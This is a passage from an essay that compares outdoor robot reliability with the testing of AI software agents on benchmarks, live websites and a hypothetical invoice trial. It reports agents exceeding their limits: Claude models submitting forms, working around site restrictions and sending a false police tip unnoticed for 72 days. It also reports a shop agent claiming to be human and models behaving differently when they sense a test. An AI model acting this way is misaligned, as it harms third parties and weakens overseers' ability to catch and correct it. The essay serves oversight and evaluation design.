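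The best-documented case is a laundry deployment in which Dyna Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, 99% of them to an acceptable standard. In a separate test, its model folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. At that rate, one robot working non-stop would have folded fewer than 80,000 towels in three months, so Dyna must have used several robots or a much faster one. The towel count doesn't show how long any one robot ran.

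RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that another laundry robot, run by a partner of Physical Intelligence, worked autonomously 92% of the time. The remaining 8% comes to about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. According to a statement published by Physical Intelligence, the partner's remote specialists step in when the robot needs help.

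All these robots worked indoors. Delivery robots have worked outdoors, and for longer, including nearly two years for Uber Eats in parts of Japan. But Rivière and Denain count delivery among the simpler jobs that purpose-built systems already do well. The robots stay within small zones and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road. Their record therefore doesn't show that broad training makes a robot robust outdoors.

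### Which failures more data can remove

The evidence that scale helps is strongest for failures of recognition and choice. Besides the tests in new homes, 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that the company Generalist raised its average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99% with a new model, after its training data passed 500,000 hours. Toyota's research institute ran 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a broadly trained model, adapted to each task, matched or beat specialist models on nearly every task, according to Rivière and Denain. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claims that one model can now match the company's adapted specialist models and perform tasks absent from its training data.

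Many failures in older field robots were of this kind. The sugar beet robot that steered into the next row when plants were missing would probably have benefited from more varied training examples. More training data is a less convincing remedy for hardware faults. According to the investment-research firm Sacra, Figure redesigned the forearm and wrist electronics after its earlier robots worked in a BMW factory, because those parts had been unreliable. A larger training set would not have fixed those electronics or ALFRED's worn-out battery.

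Broad training can, however, help robots cope with some hardware faults. Rivière and Denain describe a controller from SkildAI, trained in simulation on many robot bodies, that adjusts to jammed motors and missing limbs. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, the model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* succeeded in 84% of trials with blurred or distorted images. A model can learn to work around a damaged part if its training includes similar damage and the rest of the robot can still do the job.

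Traction has a physical limit that no amount of data changes. A wheeled robot can't hold its position on a slope steeper than

$$\theta_{\max} = \arctan \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is again the coefficient of friction. That is about 17 degrees at a friction of 0.3 and 11 degrees at 0.2. A better model could choose another route, provided that its sensors show the difference. The loose soil of Summerland Trail on Mars fooled even experienced planners.

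One way to separate the two kinds of failure is to let a skilled person steer the same robot through the same task, using only its cameras. *RoboDojo* (2026) included such a comparison in its real-world tests. Ten models each made 180 attempts at 18 tasks, with a standard procedure for resetting the scene, alongside operators who each had more than 1,500 hours of practice. If the model succeeds at a rate of $s_m$ and the person at $s_h$, then the share of the model's failures that better control could remove is roughly

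$$\frac{s_h - s_m}{1 - s_m}.$$

If a person steering Figure's robot could complete 90% of the chores, better control could remove about 77% of the failures behind the 56% success rate. The rest would need a better robot or more time. This estimate is rough because human performance is not a strict upper limit. Black and colleagues' model did better when it chose its own intermediate steps than when an expert chose them.

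This share would probably change with the seasons outdoors. A person could guide a robot past unfamiliar bushes in summer, but could not have driven the Quebec robot out of the wet April snow that stopped it if its wheels had no grip.

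## Tests of software agents on live systems, and what field robotics suggests for them

General-purpose models like the one that directed a humanoid around an unfamiliar kitchen mostly act through software. A *software agent* is a program in which such a model carries out a task by itself, for example by clicking on web pages, sending email or running code. The websites and business systems it uses keep changing after testing ends, as a forest does.

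### An office where the date never changes

Developers usually test agents on short tasks in a frozen environment and report one success rate. A typical example is WorkBench, a simulated office where the date is always 30 November 2023. It has five databases, including a calendar with 300 events and an inbox with 500 emails. For each of 690 tasks, such as moving a meeting, the agent has 26 tools and up to 20 steps. A program then compares the databases with the right answer.

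Styles and Miller (2026) tested 24 models in *WorkBench Revisited*. The best, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks, while the best agent of March 2024 completed 43%. Harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%. Some of the improvement in completion rates comes from corrections to the test. GPT-4, the previous leader, scored 49% on the original version and 57% after Styles and Miller corrected faulty answers and instructions. The tasks have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have learned some of the answers in training.

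Styles and Miller call the scores an optimistic estimate of how reliable agents would be at work, because a real inbox holds thousands of old messages and spam. Even at a harm rate of 1.9%, an agent that did 50 such tasks a day would cause harm about once a day.

The design is still common. *EgoUseBench* (November 2026) changes the information available to the agent during a task, but it runs each task only once per condition, for up to 20 steps, and uses success rate as its main measure.

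### Running the same task five times

Running each task once can't distinguish between two kinds of agent with a 90% success rate. One kind always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, so an office can give those tasks to a person. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any task, so its chance of getting the same task right five times in a row is only 59%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. If a model succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

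$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, but only 0.36 if four succeed. The measure should therefore be read alongside the success rate, since an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score.

Consistency was low for all the models. The overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and calibrated confidence, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in research. Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail at random, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Most models handled the faults and new formats well, but many did worse with the reworded instructions.

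These results conflict less with the WorkBench scores than they seem to. In both studies, newer models broke fewer rules or did less harm. The apparent disagreement is about whether models do the same thing every time, which WorkBench does not measure. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial faults and format changes covered only some of the changes a deployed agent meets, so good scores on those tests don't show that an agent would cope with the rest.

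### Tests on live websites

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from a widely used 2023 collection and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They then put together 300 working tasks on 136 live websites. The best of six agents, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61%, although developers had been reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark.

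Harder tasks and stricter scoring probably explain most of this gap, since WebVoyager also uses live websites. WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A crude program that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of them, but only 22% of a sample of the new tasks. WebVoyager's automatic scoring also agreed poorly with human judges.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on booking appointments, placing orders and filling in job applications on 144 live platforms. A browser extension blocked the final request, so no order went through. The best of eight models completed 33.3% of 153 tasks in April. Its success rate ranged from 11% on software-development tasks to 50% on finance tasks, but the published percentages imply only six finance tasks.

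Some sites blocked the agents as suspected bots. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on live sites can reflect both the agent's limitations and the site's restrictions. Developers need to separate the two causes, although a customer who wanted an appointment doesn't get one in either case.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about change over time. Its 77 tasks include comparing products and planning trips, and the two best systems passed 42 of them. The team also stored a set of agents' answers and later rechecked them against the live web. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30, as the cited pages changed. But when three agents did the tasks afresh 30 days apart, their scores did not systematically decline.

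A stored answer goes out of date like a robot's old map, but an agent that looks everything up again can be robust to the same changes. However, the evidence covers only one month and tasks that mostly involve reading. An agent that has to operate a redesigned booking form could still fail.

Researchers can simulate a redesign instead of waiting for one. *TimeWarp* (2026) rebuilt the same websites in six designs based on the history of the web, with identical content. In one version of the news site, the search box appears only after a click on an icon. This kind of test is close to a teach-and-repeat trial, because the task stays the same while the appearance changes.

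### Agents left running for weeks

Few published tests run an agent for weeks. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. It lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. Around 1 April, it claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer. It then went back to normal, and nobody established exactly why.

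Andon Labs had earlier simulated a vending-machine business, in which the same model could do well in one run and fail in the next. Unlike a real shop, a simulation can repeat the same months many times, but the simulated customers could not haggle. Both tests used models that are now old, so the losses are poor evidence about current agents. The shop was also a single trial, regardless of how many sales it made.

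Long tasks don't test robustness if the computer stays the same throughout. *OS-Marathon* (2026) has agents repeat the same operations many times on an unchanging computer, so it measures only how long they can keep working without a mistake. The best agent finished 11.5% of tasks, compared with 82.6% for people.

### How long an unwanted action can go unnoticed

A software agent's mistake may leave no visible trace, whereas someone on a farm usually notices a robot in the wrong row. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models submitted a form they should not have or worked around restrictions on real websites. The company considers the harm minimal.

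In one case, a model sent false information to a police website on 18 July. Anthropic did not discover this until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

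An unrelated incident from January 2026 took until August to find. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that also turned out to have internet access. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

A count of zero failures in an agent's log therefore means only that nobody has found one. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of tasks goes wrong unnoticed, the agent does $N$ tasks a day, and people check a random share $q$ of them. The average wait until a check finds the first error is about

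$$D = \frac{1}{\lambda N q}$$

days. With one bad task in 1,000, 100 tasks a day and 10% checked, the wait is 100 days. Checking everything cuts it to ten.

Incidents have also made live tests harder to justify. In a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access, 9 of 43 runs affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the institute no longer provides such access as standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). These precautions are reasonable, but they push testing back towards frozen environments. The blocking method in *ClawBench* is a good compromise for many tasks, but it can't cover work with several irreversible steps, which Zhang and colleagues had to leave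 out.

### Field practices worth copying

Comparing against a simple baseline is the easiest practice to copy from field robotics. In the Quebec forest, wheel counts beat most of the camera and radar programs. For web agents, the Google-search program showed how easy WebVoyager was. Older agents are also useful baselines. Xue and colleagues found that most of the newer agents they tested did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), SeeAct with a newer model had the best of 22 results on the same 300 tasks. It completed 42.3% at a total cost of $171, while the best result from another agent program was 40.0% at $1,577.

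Separating results by condition is as important for software agents on different websites as it is for robots in different weather. The strongest agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) completed 76.3% of tasks on a single website but 35.4% of those that involved several. Its overall rate was 73.9% because only 48 of the 812 tasks involved several sites. At those rates, the agent would complete about 56% of tasks in an office where half the tasks involved several sites.

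Tests of software agents should count every aborted run as a failure. Huang and colleagues excluded attempts that timed out or crashed and repeated them until one ran cleanly. That is a fair way to compare models, but it overstates how often an agent would succeed for a user. If one attempt in ten had timed out or crashed, the best pass rate would fall from 54.5% to 49% on first attempts.

Agents get no human help in benchmarks, so there is none to record. In daily use, help can take a lot of time, as it did on the conventional beet farm in Bavaria. An office should record how long people spend helping an agent, since a single intervention can take ten seconds or an afternoon.

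Mines also write down where and when their trucks may drive. Utah has set similar written limits for a health pilot that allows Nolla Health's AI to prescribe acne treatments, one of three new pilots described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months, limits the company to the activities in its written proposal and requires all parties to sign any change. It also states that the permission is not an endorsement.

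*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which supervision loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. By the 3/n rule, 100 patients without a serious error would still be consistent with a serious-error rate of up to 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%.

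Those limits apply to the average patient. Some acne treatments are unsuitable in pregnancy, and if one patient in 100 were pregnant, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 included none. Loosening supervision should therefore depend on having seen enough patients in each risky group, as well as enough in total.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Seasons change gradually and recur, whereas a software company can redesign a page overnight and the old page never comes back. Last year's log is therefore less useful for a software agent than a record of last winter is for an outdoor robot. Some office conditions do recur, such as the end of the financial year. Software also has a large advantage, because engineers can often test an agent on a new version before its release, but they can't test a robot in next January's snow ahead of time.

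Copies of one model fail together. A fleet of robots shares software too, but its tyres and batteries wear out separately. If 1,000 copies of an agent misread the same new form on the same morning, they provide about as much evidence as one copy. When the outcomes of any two of $n$ tasks have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent tasks that would give an equally precise average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

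If the outcomes of 1,000 tasks in one day have a correlation of only 0.01, they give about as much information as 91 independent tasks. As with robot failures that cluster by day, the number of different days, forms and software versions is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of tasks.

Unlike the maize around a field robot, the people around a software agent react to it. The shop's customers learned to ask for discounts, and websites block programs that type unlike a person. Mines have a milder version of this problem, because drivers come to rely on the trucks to stop. An agent's first month in an office may be its easiest, because fraudsters have not yet learned what it will accept, and repeating an old test can't show how it will handle what they try later.

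A language model can also pick up from its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested, and act more or less carefully as a result. Whether a robot slips on ice doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring. In the cybersecurity incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, although it was connected to real systems. The best protection is to score ordinary work, without anything that distinguishes the scored tasks, and compare the results with those of announced tests.

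The field practices still have some use, but an office should expect sudden, shared failures. A long record without such failures is less reassuring for software agents than it would be for a robot.

### When the model is replaced before the trial ends

The hardest objection to answer about long trials is that the model will have been replaced before the results arrive. In June 2026, the two best models on WorkBench were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. By November, Huang and colleagues were testing Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A year-long trial of the June models would produce a precise estimate for software that few people still used.

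One response is to turn the trial into a *replay set*. The office saves each task with the emails, records and files as they were at the time, and runs every new model on the saved tasks within hours. These tasks preserve rare conditions, such as last December's closing of the accounts. But a replay can't show how a supplier would have answered a different email, and the tasks become outdated, as nearly half of the old web tasks did.

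A *shadow trial* avoids stale tasks. The agent receives the same live work as the staff, but the office does not act on its output, so a new model can start on the day of its release without risk to customers. The office compares the agent's decisions with those of the staff, who can also be wrong. Like a replay, a shadow trial does not show the consequences of the agent's own actions.

An incident register stays useful longest because many hazards persist when the software changes. Western Australia's mining summaries cover eleven years and many versions of the trucks' software, and wet ramps are still a hazard. An office can keep a similar list of what went wrong, under which conditions, and how long it took someone to notice, then test each new model on every entry. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the usual measures for agents that act on outside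 systems, so the register should also record whether anyone could undo the damage.

An office that changes its model keeps part of its system, including the permissions, the checks and the staff who do them. But the program that connects the model to its tools also affects performance, and an office that changes both the model and this program at once has a new system. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of tasks in one such program and 13% in another, though the better result also came with a higher effort setting.

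These replies answer much of the objection. They preserve the lessons of a long trial about conditions and hazards, and they catch many regressions quickly. But the failure rate doesn't carry over to a new version, so each version needs some supervised live work. Agents can at least complete ordinary tasks far faster than robots can accumulate operating hours.

### A six-month trial in an accounts office

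A hypothetical wholesaler receives 60 supplier invoices each working day and wants an agent to match them to orders, enter them in the accounts and write to suppliers about mistakes. The operating limits allow the agent to handle invoices of up to €5,000 from known suppliers and to email only addresses already on file. The agent may not change bank details, release payments or submit web forms, and the accounting system enforces this through its permissions. Anything outside the limits goes to a person.

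The trial lasts 26 weeks, from July to December, and includes 7,800 invoices:

| Weeks | Invoices | What the agent may do | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1,200 | work in shadow, with no effect | everything, against the staff's own entries |
| 5–10 | 1,800 | propose actions | every action before it takes effect |
| 11–18 | 2,400 | act within its limits | everything by the next working day |
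| 19–26 | 2,400 | act within its limits | a random 10%, plus all invoices of rare types |

The baseline is the office's existing rule-based matching program, run on the same invoices. If it handles nearly as many correctly as the agent does, the agent may not be worth supervising.

Staff record results separately for routine invoices, poor scans, mismatched orders, new invoice layouts and the last three days of each month. To test conditions that would otherwise be too rare, they also switch off the order database for an hour and slip 60 fake requests to change a supplier's bank details into the ordinary mail. If the agent refuses all 60, its true failure rate on such requests could still be 5%, which is one reason it has no permission to change bank details.

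Every invoice must end up in one of five counts. A four-week period might look like this:

| Outcome | Invoices | Staff time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 1,020 | none |
| Correct with help | 84 | 8 minutes |
| Passed to a person, as the limits require | 48 | 6 minutes |
| Aborted by a crash or timeout | 36 | 10 minutes |
| Wrong | 12 | 45 minutes |
| Total | 1,200 | 31 hours in all |

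A seller could advertise a 98.9% success rate by leaving out the invoices the agent aborted or passed on and counting the ones it needed help with as successes. The agent completed 85% without help. If an invoice takes a person six minutes, doing them all by hand took 120 hours. The agent cuts this to 31 hours, plus time for checking. At two minutes a check, approving every invoice adds 40 hours, while sampling a tenth of them adds four. The office therefore gets most of the benefit only once it trusts the agent enough to supervise it less.

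Teams have to set stopping rules before a trial starts, because a team that has spent four months on an agent will find reasons to continue the trial.

- **A serious error**, such as confidential prices sent to the wrong supplier, stops the agent at once. After a repair, it goes back one stage and the count of clean invoices restarts at zero.
- **Eight or more minor errors in a week** also stop it while people check all 300 of the week's invoices. If the normal error rate is 1%, random errors would trigger this about once in 84 weeks. If the rate rose to 4%, the rule would catch it within a week 91% of the time.
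- **A new model, agent program or accounting release** sends the agent through the replay set and then back to a week of approved actions.
- **An action outside the limits that nobody noticed for five working days** stops the trial, because the checking has failed, even if the action did no harm.

In the last stage, people check only about 30 random invoices a week, so the weekly error rule has to change. If the error rate rose to 4%, a rule of stopping at three errors would have only a 12% chance of catching the rise in any given week. Catching it would take about eight weeks on average, as long as the whole stage. The office can shorten the wait by checking more invoices or by running the full replay set every week.

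If no serious error occurs, the 1,800 approved invoices limit the error rate to at most about one in 600. At 60 invoices a day, that could still mean an error every ten working days. Including the 2,400 invoices that people checked in full afterwards lowers the limit to one error every 23 working days, provided that errors are independent and the version has not changed. By the same calculation as for clean winters, six clean month-ends leave a chance of up to 39% that the next one goes wrong. The office could learn more by replaying two years of old month-ends, but the trial contains only one December, so staff should go back to approving every action next December.
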